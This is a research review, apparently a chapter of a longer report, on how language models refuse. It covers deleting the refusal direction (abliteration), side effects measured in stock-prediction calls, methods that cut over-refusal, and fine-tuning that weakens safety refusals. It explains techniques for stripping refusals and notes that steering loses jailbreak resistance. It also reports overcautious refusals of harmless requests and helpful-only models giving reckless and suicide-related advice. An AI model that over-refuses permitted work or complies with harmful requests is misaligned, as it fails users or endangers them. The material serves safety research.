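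In a test of what models do unprompted, a model that volunteers reckless instructions, as the helpful-only GPT-4o did, might instead seem more dangerous than the version the public will use. In the influence-campaign test, Anthropic found the helpful-only Opus 5.5 more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1, but small differences of this kind could also partly reflect how thoroughly the compliance training had worked on each model.

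*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report safety tests both with and without safeguards. It criticises Anthropic for testing "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term. Publishing both sets of results would show how much the safeguards reduce harmful answers, but not whether compliance training had changed the model's abilities. To check that, a developer could compare both versions on difficult but harmless tasks, such as planning an ordinary laboratory experiment and finding the errors in it. Neither version would refuse these tasks, so refusals could not explain a difference in performance.

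Even matching scores on such tasks would not reveal changes in character. OpenAI was already using its helpful-only GPT-4o for internal evaluations when Wang and colleagues found the suicide recommendations, which they describe as previously unknown. They had asked the model open-ended questions about everyday life, which tests of dangerous abilities have little reason to include.

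## Deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights

Compliance training shows a model what to say instead of refusing, so its side effects may come from the examples or rewards rather than from the loss of refusals. Deleting the refusal direction avoids this ambiguity because it edits the weights directly, without example answers. It still has side effects, though they are mostly smaller than those of training on harmful answers. The most detailed test of how the edit, commonly called abliteration, affects a model's general disposition is *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026). Two edited models became more optimistic about share prices, even though the original models had never refused to predict them.

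### A direction that controls refusal

Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calculated a "refusal direction" for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing the part of the activations along this direction made the models refuse far less, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Editing the weights so that no layer can add to the activations along this direction makes the removal permanent.

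Deleting the refusal direction might affect more than refusals, as a toy example shows. Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the first axis. Deleting it would set the first number to zero for every input, so both averages would become (0, 2) and the model would lose the signal that triggered refusals. If the model also used that number to judge the risks in a business plan, that judgment would change too.

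Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction represents, but suggested it might be "harm" or "danger". They found few side effects from deleting it. Scores for general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic barely moved, and preliminary checks suggested that the models' personalities had not changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model from each of five families. The researchers noted that its questions, on subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to those that models refuse.

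Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found larger losses on the same test, averaging 5.6 points across seven models. They then searched for directions that would control refusal while changing harmless answers as little as possible. Deleting these directions removed refusals about as well but lowered scores by only 3.1 points on average. Much of the original loss therefore came from the choice of direction rather than from removing refusals.

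### Less damage than harmful examples

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared deleting the refusal direction with supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers in a Qwen and a Llama model. Both methods produced almost complete compliance, but fine-tuning did much broader damage. It reduced general ability the most, caused the largest shifts on personality questionnaires and badly impaired the models' judgments of whether a request broke safety rules. After deletion, those judgments became moderately worse in Qwen but stayed close to the original in Llama, so a model can help with a request it still identifies as harmful.

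*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) found that, averaged over six models, deletion raised the rate of false answers on TruthfulQA by 3.6 points and cut general skill by 2.2%, while fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples raised the rate by 8.9 points and cut skill by 13.4%. These comparisons suggest that harmful data cause much of the damage, but they may overstate the data's share, since fine-tuning on any new text can reduce a model's abilities.

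Later training can also bring refusals back. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on a general dataset substantially reversed the deletion, but a run of RLHF did not. The two runs used different data, so they don't establish which method is better at restoring refusals.

### More than one direction

Refusal now looks less simple than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every direction controls it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some kinds concerned harmful requests, while others concerned missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities or professional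 advice it was not qualified to give.

The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Deleting one of two directions with a similarity of 0.5 leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the other's length. Consistent with this, models with the safety direction deleted still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

Adding any of the 11 directions made a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Deleting a direction calculated from all 11 kinds of refusal together weakened every kind. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core, with more specialised features around it. Their results for single directions are harder to interpret, because they write that safety refusals collapsed after the safety direction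 was deleted, but a table reports that this deletion turned only 2% to 14% of refused harmful prompts into answers.

Recognising harm and declining to help also seem to be partly separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model, the direction that distinguishes harmful requests is almost at right angles to the change in activations during a refusal. This fits Kabir and Tiganj's finding that models can comply with requests they classify as harmful. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that parts of the refusal direction affect the form a refusal takes. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, deleting such a part cut outright refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. In more than half of the lost refusals, the model instead deflected by changing the subject or reframing the request. Treating every response without a phrase such as "I cannot"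 as compliance would therefore overstate how often the model complied.

If the refusal direction is a blend of several things, and the blend differs between models, deleting it could have different side effects in each model.

### Stock calls that no model refused

Fafuła tested for such side effects with a task that leaves little room for skill and gives a model no reason to refuse. The task came from a non-commercial simulator of an AI-run fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. A model playing a research director reads four analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate, then predicts whether a stock will rise or fall. It also gives a time horizon, its confidence from 0 to 1, and a one-sentence criticism of its decision.

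Fafuła saved the reports and debates from 18 weeks in 2026 and gave them to four models. Two were the original aligned chat models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, and the other two were altered versions with the refusal direction removed. Each model made five calls on each of 60 stocks every week, or 5,400 calls per model and 21,600 in all. The original models never refused. The table shows how the altered models differed from the originals, with 95% intervals in brackets.

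| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
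| Calls with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |

None of the four models showed any skill at predicting prices, so the extra optimism did not come from reading the evidence better. A general loss of ability is also an unlikely cause, because both Qwen versions followed the required format equally well, yet their calls differed. The altered Gemma did become somewhat vaguer about what would change its call, naming a specific price or level in 85% of calls instead of 95%.

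The results on language are less clear. Fafuła describes the longer text as self-justification, but the instructions asked for criticism of the decision, so the extra length might be fuller criticism. The altered models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" but more concessions. If concessions also count as doubt, the total rose by 0.43 per 100 words in Gemma and fell by 1.17 in Qwen.

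### Why opposite shifts in confidence matter

After the deletion, Qwen's confidence rose but Gemma's fell, and the share of Gemma's calls with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. These results don't fit the simplest version of the disinhibition explanation for the side effects, in which refusal training makes a model timid in general and deletion removes that timidity, because confidence would then rise in every model. The same person had altered both models, so Fafuła attributes the difference to the original models and concludes that the deletion disturbed a decision process unrelated to refusal.

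This is good evidence that deleting the refusal direction doesn't make all models bolder, but it doesn't rule out disinhibition. Gemma's average confidence fell by less than a hundredth of the scale. The two models may also have learned different kinds of caution, so removing it could affect them differently. Fafuła argues that there was no inhibition to remove because the original models never refused the task. But a cautious model can hedge without refusing, and stock predictions are close to professional advice, one of Joad and colleagues' 11 categories.

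Release seems the better explanation for a result in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The researchers planted a concept, such as "bread", in the activations of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Deleting the refusal direction raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that alignment training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. Fine-tuning models to affirm that they have thoughts also increased detection substantially, which supports this explanation.

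Even so, deleting the refusal direction moved Gemma3-27B further from its pretrained state in how well it detected injected thoughts. The base model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the gap between its correct detections and false alarms was roughly zero. The gap was 11 percentage points in the aligned model and 56 after deletion.

Deleting almost any direction might also disturb a model somewhat. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested this while studying whether models can tell their own answers from answers whose opening words someone else had inserted. Deleting the refusal direction nearly eliminated the difference in how often models said they had intended the two kinds of answer. In three of the five models with reported comparisons, this had a larger effect than deleting any of ten random directions,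 and in Gemma-3-27B deleting random directions did almost nothing. But in Qwen3-14B, deleting a random direction had about as much effect as deleting the refusal direction. Fafuła reports no comparison with random directions, so some of the change in the stock calls could be a general effect of editing the weights.

### Safeguards and software faults

Fafuła took several precautions that are uncommon in studies of altered models. The prompts were byte-identical, and all four models ran on the same software at the same numerical precision. Each model's 300 calls in a given week concerned the same market, so they were not independent. Fafuła therefore calculated the intervals by resampling whole weeks, which treats each model's data as 18 units instead of 5,400. Intervals based on so few units can be too narrow, but the rise in optimism appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family, and the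 exceptions were small.

Fafuła also registered three predictions before collecting the data. The first, that the altered models would be more optimistic, was correct. The second was that they would make fewer calls with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but all four models made almost no such calls, so the results did not confirm it. The third was that they would express less doubt. Fafuła had promised to fix the list of doubt words in advance but did so only after the run, and so treats that result as exploratory.

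A more serious limitation is that the study covered a rising market, in which the main index gained 15.4% and rose in 12 of the 18 weeks. Both versions of each model read the same evidence, so the rising market alone can't explain the gap between them. But if deletion made a model react more strongly to whatever the reports suggested, the model would look more optimistic in a rising market and might look more pessimistic in a falling one. Fafuła replies that the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen. However, the study seems to have sorted the weeks by what happened after each call, which the models could not have known. Reports from a long decline would be a better test.

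The findings also come from one researcher's study of two model families on one task in one language, Polish. Both altered models came from one supplier, whose exact procedure is not fully public.

An earlier pilot by Fafuła produced a false result because the original and altered models had been compressed with different programs. Its main finding was that deletion had removed doubt, including nearly all low-confidence answers. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with uncompressed models, low-confidence answers became more common in the altered Gemma. The pilot's calls had also changed between repeated samples 45% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% in the main study.

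The main study also had a software fault. The altered Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting messages, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła found this by checking the exact text that reached each model, then discarded the run and repeated all 5,400 calls.

### A moderate spillover

The rise in optimism is best described as a moderate spillover. In a rough check with six sensitive prompts, the original models refused nearly all and the altered models refused 0% to 17%. If deletion lowered refusals by about 90 points, the spillover ratio for optimism is about 0.14 in Gemma and 0.08 in Qwen. The ratio for Mistral's safety refusals after cybersecurity unlearning was 0.5, although changes in stock predictions and changes in refusals are not directly comparable. Qwen's 42-point shift in time horizon gives a ratio of almost 0.5, so the apparent spillover depends heavily on the trait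 measured.

The stock-call experiment does not show that deletion took a model past its baseline. Fafuła compared the altered models only with aligned ones, so there is no baseline figure for optimism, and we cannot calculate a return fraction without one. Giving the same reports to the pretrained versions of Gemma and Qwen could provide that figure, if those models can follow the instructions well enough to make a call.

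## Reducing unwarranted refusals while keeping warranted ones

Deleting the refusal direction removes sensible refusals along with needless ones. A company that only wants its assistant to stop refusing harmless questions needs a much smaller change, which makes this a good test of whether overshooting can be avoided. The best results nearly avoid overshooting on plainly worded harmful requests, with over-refusal falling by more than 20 percentage points and harmful compliance rising by at most two, but results on jailbreaks have been much worse.

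### Too many safety examples

Teaching a model to refuse can overshoot too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned early LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the models' answers much less harmful. With 2,000, however, LLaMA-7B was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. The researchers call this needless caution "exaggerated safety".

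Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the unwarranted refusals. In a general comparison of answer quality, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples beat a reference model 33% of the time and the model trained with none beat it 30% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the unwarranted refusals arose because their training data contained too few harmless requests resembling harmful ones.

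### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in more detail in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. One of their training requests asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal an office's sensitive documents. The model should refuse, but training makes refusal more probable given the whole request, including the cabinet, the office and the phrase "explain the steps". The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part, which left a request for a legal and secure way to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents. They call this harmless remainder a refusal trigger.

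GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger in three versions, each less like the original than the one before. For the filing cabinet, the first changed only the wording, the second dropped "legally", and the third asked how to safely obtain documents from an office. The table shows how often a version of Llama-3-8B refused these harmless requests, averaged over the set. Someone had already removed this model's refusals, so the training was teaching it to refuse again.

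| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| General subject only | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column fits the account well, since the model refused more often when a request was closer to one it had learned to refuse. But it still refused almost half of the vaguest requests, which share few words with the originals. In another run, a model trained on refusals and 22,000 general instructions refused 96% of school mathematics problems. These problems have very little in common with harmful requests, so that model seems to have learned to refuse almost everything, and triggers can't be the whole explanation.

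Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the link between particular words and refusals more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers to 256 harmful requests. Most of the answers explained the danger without a stock refusal sentence, which appeared only when the request contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance with those requests stayed at 88% or 90% when the chosen word was "drug", "kill", "money" or "steal". The effect was weaker for the other words. Compliance on "money" requests fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% in every other version. With 50 test requests per word, the six-point drop for "kill" is only three answers.

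The stock sentence may cause unwarranted refusals more through its repetition than its meaning. Models trained on explanations alone complied with 71% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Opening every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" cut compliance to 44%, nearly as low as the 39% for a stock refusal. With fifteen differently worded refusals, compliance was 55%. Huang and colleagues found that repetitive refusals were also easier to remove, which gives developers another reason to vary them.

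Adding correct answers to harmless requests doesn't always solve the problem, and Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason. Each training example has a gradient, which determines how that example changes the weights. Consider a harmless request that sounds harmful, and let the model's preference for refusing it be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. A small training step on harmful requests changes this preference by approximately

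η · (ḡ · g_refuse − ḡ · g_help),

where η is the step size, ḡ is the average gradient from refusing the harmful requests, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients from refusing or answering the harmless one. Each product measures how far two examples push the weights the same way. If the products are 0.5 and 0.2, the preference for refusing rises by 0.3η.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful requests were very similar to one another, so their effects accumulated. They were also more similar to g_refuse than to g_help. Learning to refuse harmful requests therefore pushed the model towards refusing the harmless one, and the correct answers in the training data had to overcome that push.

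### Over-refusals that differ by task

Deleting the refusal direction is a crude remedy for over-refusal. To find out why, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They compared the model's activations on directly harmful requests with its activations on legitimate tasks involving alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about making chlorine gas.

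Refusals of harmful requests had much the same direction across tasks, but the direction of over-refusals varied by task. The model's activations grouped mainly by task, and a translation request it refused lay close to translation requests it had answered. In one middle layer, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Deleting the direction for harmful requests therefore reduces over-refusal only because the two directions partly overlap.

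| Intervention | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Deleting the shared direction | 25% | 20% |
| Steering each task separately | 0% | 30% |

If the intended change is the fall in over-refusal, deletion has a spillover ratio of 45/30, or 1.5, so it removed more warranted refusals than unwarranted ones. Steering each task separately lowered the ratio to 0.64, but the model still lost more than half of its warranted refusals.

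The evidence that over-refusals vary by task is limited. The main dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, 20 from sentiment analysis and 28 from translation, because the model never wrongly refused the code-breaking or document-search tasks. Maskey and colleagues report similar grouping in a larger set of tasks, but they ran each experiment only once. The partial overlap fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal share a core.

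### Moving each request just far enough

A method called ACTOR adjusts a single layer of the model and moves some requests further than others. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Just Enough Shifts*, start from the refusal direction and measure how much of each request's activation a lies along it. This part is the projection, proj(a). They then train the layer towards new activations:

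target for a harmless request = a − α · proj(a)

target for a harmful request = a + α · proj(a),

where α is a small constant. A harmless request that the model was strongly inclined to refuse moves a long way, and a borderline one moves only slightly. Harmful requests move in the opposite direction, which should strengthen the model's refusals of them. The method recalculates the refusal direction as the layer changes.

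The researchers had some evidence for scaling the shift this way. For each wrongly refused request, they searched for the smallest shift that made the model answer, and the size of that shift correlated at 0.63 with the size of the projection. When they trained the model to shift every request by the same amount, it wrote nonsense.

The next table gives average over-refusal on five benchmarks and harmful compliance on AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests.

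| Model | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| Gemma-7B | 28.2% | 23.0% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 0.29 |

In Llama-2-7B, over-refusal fell by three-quarters, while harmful compliance rose by only about three requests. The result for Gemma is much less impressive, since over-refusal fell only a little and harmful compliance rose more than in Llama.

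Chen and colleagues later retrained ACTOR on the same three models with their own data and got similar results. Over-refusal fell by 26 points in Llama-2-7B, 24 in Llama-2-13B and 8 in Gemma, while scores on two safety tests fell by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Replication by a second team makes the result much more credible, though all three models are now old.

The narrow change depends on choosing the right α. Smaller values had little effect on Llama-2-7B, and larger ones quickly made it unsafe. Dabas and colleagues tried several values for each model and reported the best, so a developer who can't test as thoroughly might do worse.

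The benchmarks may also overstate the benefit, because people disagree about which requests are harmless. One test prompt is about how board game players could claim more fictional children than they have without the rule enforcer noticing. The adjusted model suggested forging birth certificates, which is reasonable advice within a game. But Dabas and colleagues point out that one benchmark also labels a request for illicit trading techniques as harmless. A stricter developer would count answering it as harmful compliance.

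### Passing the general tests and failing a closely related one

AdvBench requests are blunt, but people who want to misuse a model may disguise their requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) therefore distinguish three kinds of specificity. An intervention has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. It has control specificity if it preserves a closely related behaviour, here refusing harmful requests. It has robust specificity if that behaviour also survives a change in circumstances, such as a jailbreak.

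They applied five steering methods, which change a model's activations but not its weights, to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the data used to set up each method included refusals of harmful requests, so that the methods would preserve those refusals. One method, partial orthogonalisation, also removes from the over-refusal direction whatever it shares with the direction for warranted refusals. The table shows its effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

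| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless OR-Bench requests | 43% | 100% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55% | 54% |
| Safe answers to plain harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| Safe answers to harmful requests with a jailbreak added | 55% | 30% |

A developer who ran only the first three tests would probably have released this model. The fourth test showed that it had lost almost half its resistance to jailbreaks. Resistance fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé did not test the pretrained models, so we can't tell from their results whether any model fell below its baseline.

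Their explanation is that a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request as if it were harmless. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the activations for disguised harmful requests lay much closer to those for harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more likely to answer requests in that region will therefore affect the disguised ones too.

They also suggest that the methods that reduce over-refusal most tend to weaken resistance to jailbreaks most. One of their results doesn't fit that trade-off. A method that learns its steering direction from example answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with OR-Bench requests by 21 points and its resistance to jailbreaks by 19, so steering can make a model less helpful and easier to jailbreak at the same time.

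### Which precautions kept the change narrow

Training examples seem to matter more than the training method. Chen and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful requests with refusals, everyday requests with answers, and harmless requests that sound harmful. This reduced Llama-2-7B's average over-refusal from 38% to 15%, compared with 12% for the ACTOR method trained on similar data. For Llama-2-13B, both methods resulted in 16%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered both models' safety scores by at most about two points.

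Chen and colleagues' own method did better still. When the model trains on a harmless request that sounds harmful, the method removes the part of the update that lies along the main gradients for harmful requests. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. Over-refusal in Llama-2-7B fell to 9%. In Gemma, where ACTOR had performed poorly, it fell from 28% to 14%. Gemma's safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, rose from 90% to 97%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that score to 96%, so most of the gain probably came from the data.

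The harmless examples help most when they closely resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues trained one model on refusals and 248 refusal triggers with helpful answers, and another on refusals and the 22,000 general instructions. The first refused 59% of hard but harmless OR-Bench requests, and the second refused nearly all of them. However, the first model also failed to refuse 8% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 1.4% for the second. Xue and colleagues also write that matched examples brought refusals of harmless requests below their level before safety training, but in this experiment those refusals stayed above that level on all five benchmarks.

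Leaving the stock refusal sentence out of the training data is the method that has been tested most rigorously. Kim and Kim compared models on four benchmarks that include jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 20% of harmful requests after training on explanations alone and 21% with the stock sentence included. Mistral-7B's rates were 15% and 16%. However, Kim and Kim started from base models, so their experiment shows how to avoid creating over-refusal but doesn't show that the same data would safely remove it from a finished assistant.

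A developer can also reduce unwarranted refusals without changing the weights. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a helpful answer are still among its likely next tokens. Their method compares the model's predictions with and without an extreme safety instruction, then uses the difference to adjust the probability of refusing. On average, it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. The benefit was smaller than ACTOR's in the Llama models, but there was no measured loss of safety.

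The most common precaution is to include harmful requests with refusals in the training data. In Goyal and Daumé's results, this mostly preserved refusals of plain harmful requests but did not prevent the loss of resistance to jailbreaks. ACTOR takes the same precaution and changes the weights permanently, but its main safety results come from plain requests alone. Testing the model on those requests with jailbreaks added, before and after the adjustment, would show whether the spillover is as small as 0.02.

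## Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident

Fine-tuning a model to teach it a task or a style of answer can weaken its refusals, even when the developers don't intend this and nothing in the training data is harmful. In the largest study of the problem, this happened in 84 of 138 fine-tuned models. Their internal states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models refused the harmful ones less often.

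### Harmless data, more harmful answers

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each response for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses rated 5.

| Model and training data | Before | After |
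|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

Harmless data weakened refusals much less than openly harmful examples, which raised the rates to 92% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% in Llama-2. Whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on, both models complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others. Adding up to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, a form of replay, only brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to about 20%.

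Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but didn't test either one. The model might have forgotten its safety training, or training it to be helpful might have worked against its training to be harmless.

### Which data weakened refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, looked for signs of forgetting in many more models. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 105 fine-tuned models. They made another 15 from a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and 18 more by training every weight of two of the seven chat models on three of the datasets.

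Refusal counted as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. The next table covers the seven main models, with 21 LoRA runs per dataset.

| Training data | Content | Runs that weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 3 |
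| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 |

The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. All three GSM8K cases came from one model, OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose from 1% to between 24% and 36%. Cao and colleagues don't explain why fine-tuning on mathematics problems affected this model but not the others.

The random seed also made a large difference. Three runs of Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca that differed only in seed ended with harmful compliance of 10%, 13% and 36%. A developer who tested one run and found it safe would have little reason to trust the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller spread. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed.

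Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from the content of the data or from the process of fine-tuning. They had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. Harmful compliance rose much less than after training on the original answers, which suggests that the content was responsible. This fits well with Wang and colleagues' finding that human-written text disrupted GPT-4o more than lightly rewritten versions of the same text. However, Fraser and colleagues describe their models as instruction-tuned but link to files named after the pretrained releases. If they used those files, some of the rise may only show a base model learning to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

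### Reading harmfulness at two positions

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model has stopped detecting harm or still detects it and answers anyway. To find out, Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states. They fitted each probe on an aligned model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Reusing the same probe tests whether the information is still encoded as it was in the original model, since a newly fitted probe could succeed even if the encoding had changed.

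They took readings at the last token of the user's request, when the model has processed the whole request, and at the last token of the chat template, where it computes the first token of its answer. The chat template is the fixed formatting that begins the assistant's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) had already given a reason to look at both positions. In that study, steering a model along a harmfulness direction could make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instructions harmful.

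The measure of separation was

d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores.

Retention is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the aligned model, so 1 means no change. These are the medians:

| Position | Models that weakened refusal | Models that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

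At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models with weakened refusals retained only about 0.4 of their original separation between harmful and harmless requests, because the gap between the two averages shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Harmless requests stayed where they were, and harmful ones moved towards them.

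One test request asked for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, this request scored 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct just before the answer, and the model refused. After the model was trained on Alpaca, the probe still classified the request as harmful at the request's last token, but the score just before the answer fell to 0.52, and the model began a numbered plan for the robbery. When the model was trained on GSM8K, the score was 1.01, and it refused.

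The score measures a tendency and doesn't determine what the model will do. In the same Alpaca-trained model, the score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still advised against it.

Across the models whose refusals had weakened, the median score just before the answer was 0.39 for harmful requests they complied with and 0.62 for those they still refused. The original models' scores barely predicted which requests the fine-tuned models would comply with, so fine-tuning affected more than the borderline requests.

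The internal change also came before most of the change in behaviour. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention just before the answer had dropped to 0.50 an eighth of the way through training, close to its final 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order is consistent with the internal change causing the weaker refusals, but a common cause could also produce it.

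### Readable is not the same as used

After fine-tuning, a probe can still detect harmfulness at the end of the request. This is evidence against the simplest version of forgetting, in which the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But a probe shows only that the information is available in the model's activations. The model might base its refusals on something else, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

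The result also doesn't show that safety training survived. Other researchers had already found that harmfulness can be detected in base models, so much of what the probe detects at the end of the request probably comes from pretraining. If so, alignment training mainly added the link between recognizing harm and refusing, which is where the damage appeared.

Some of the near-perfect separation also came from the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes could partly rely on style. On requests from new sources, models with weakened refusal retained 0.84 of the original separation at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer. Separation still fell less at the end of the request, but recognition of harmful requests seems to have weakened too. Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor reading the end of the request would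 keep working after fine-tuning. However, with its original threshold, the probe at that position flagged only 27% to 51% of unfamiliar harmful requests even in the aligned models.

As a check, they also trained a probe to detect whether a request was long or short, which has nothing to do with harm. Just before the answer, this probe kept 0.72 of its separation where refusals had survived and 0.58 where they had weakened. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs this position in general, but the harmfulness reading tracked the loss of refusals much more closely.

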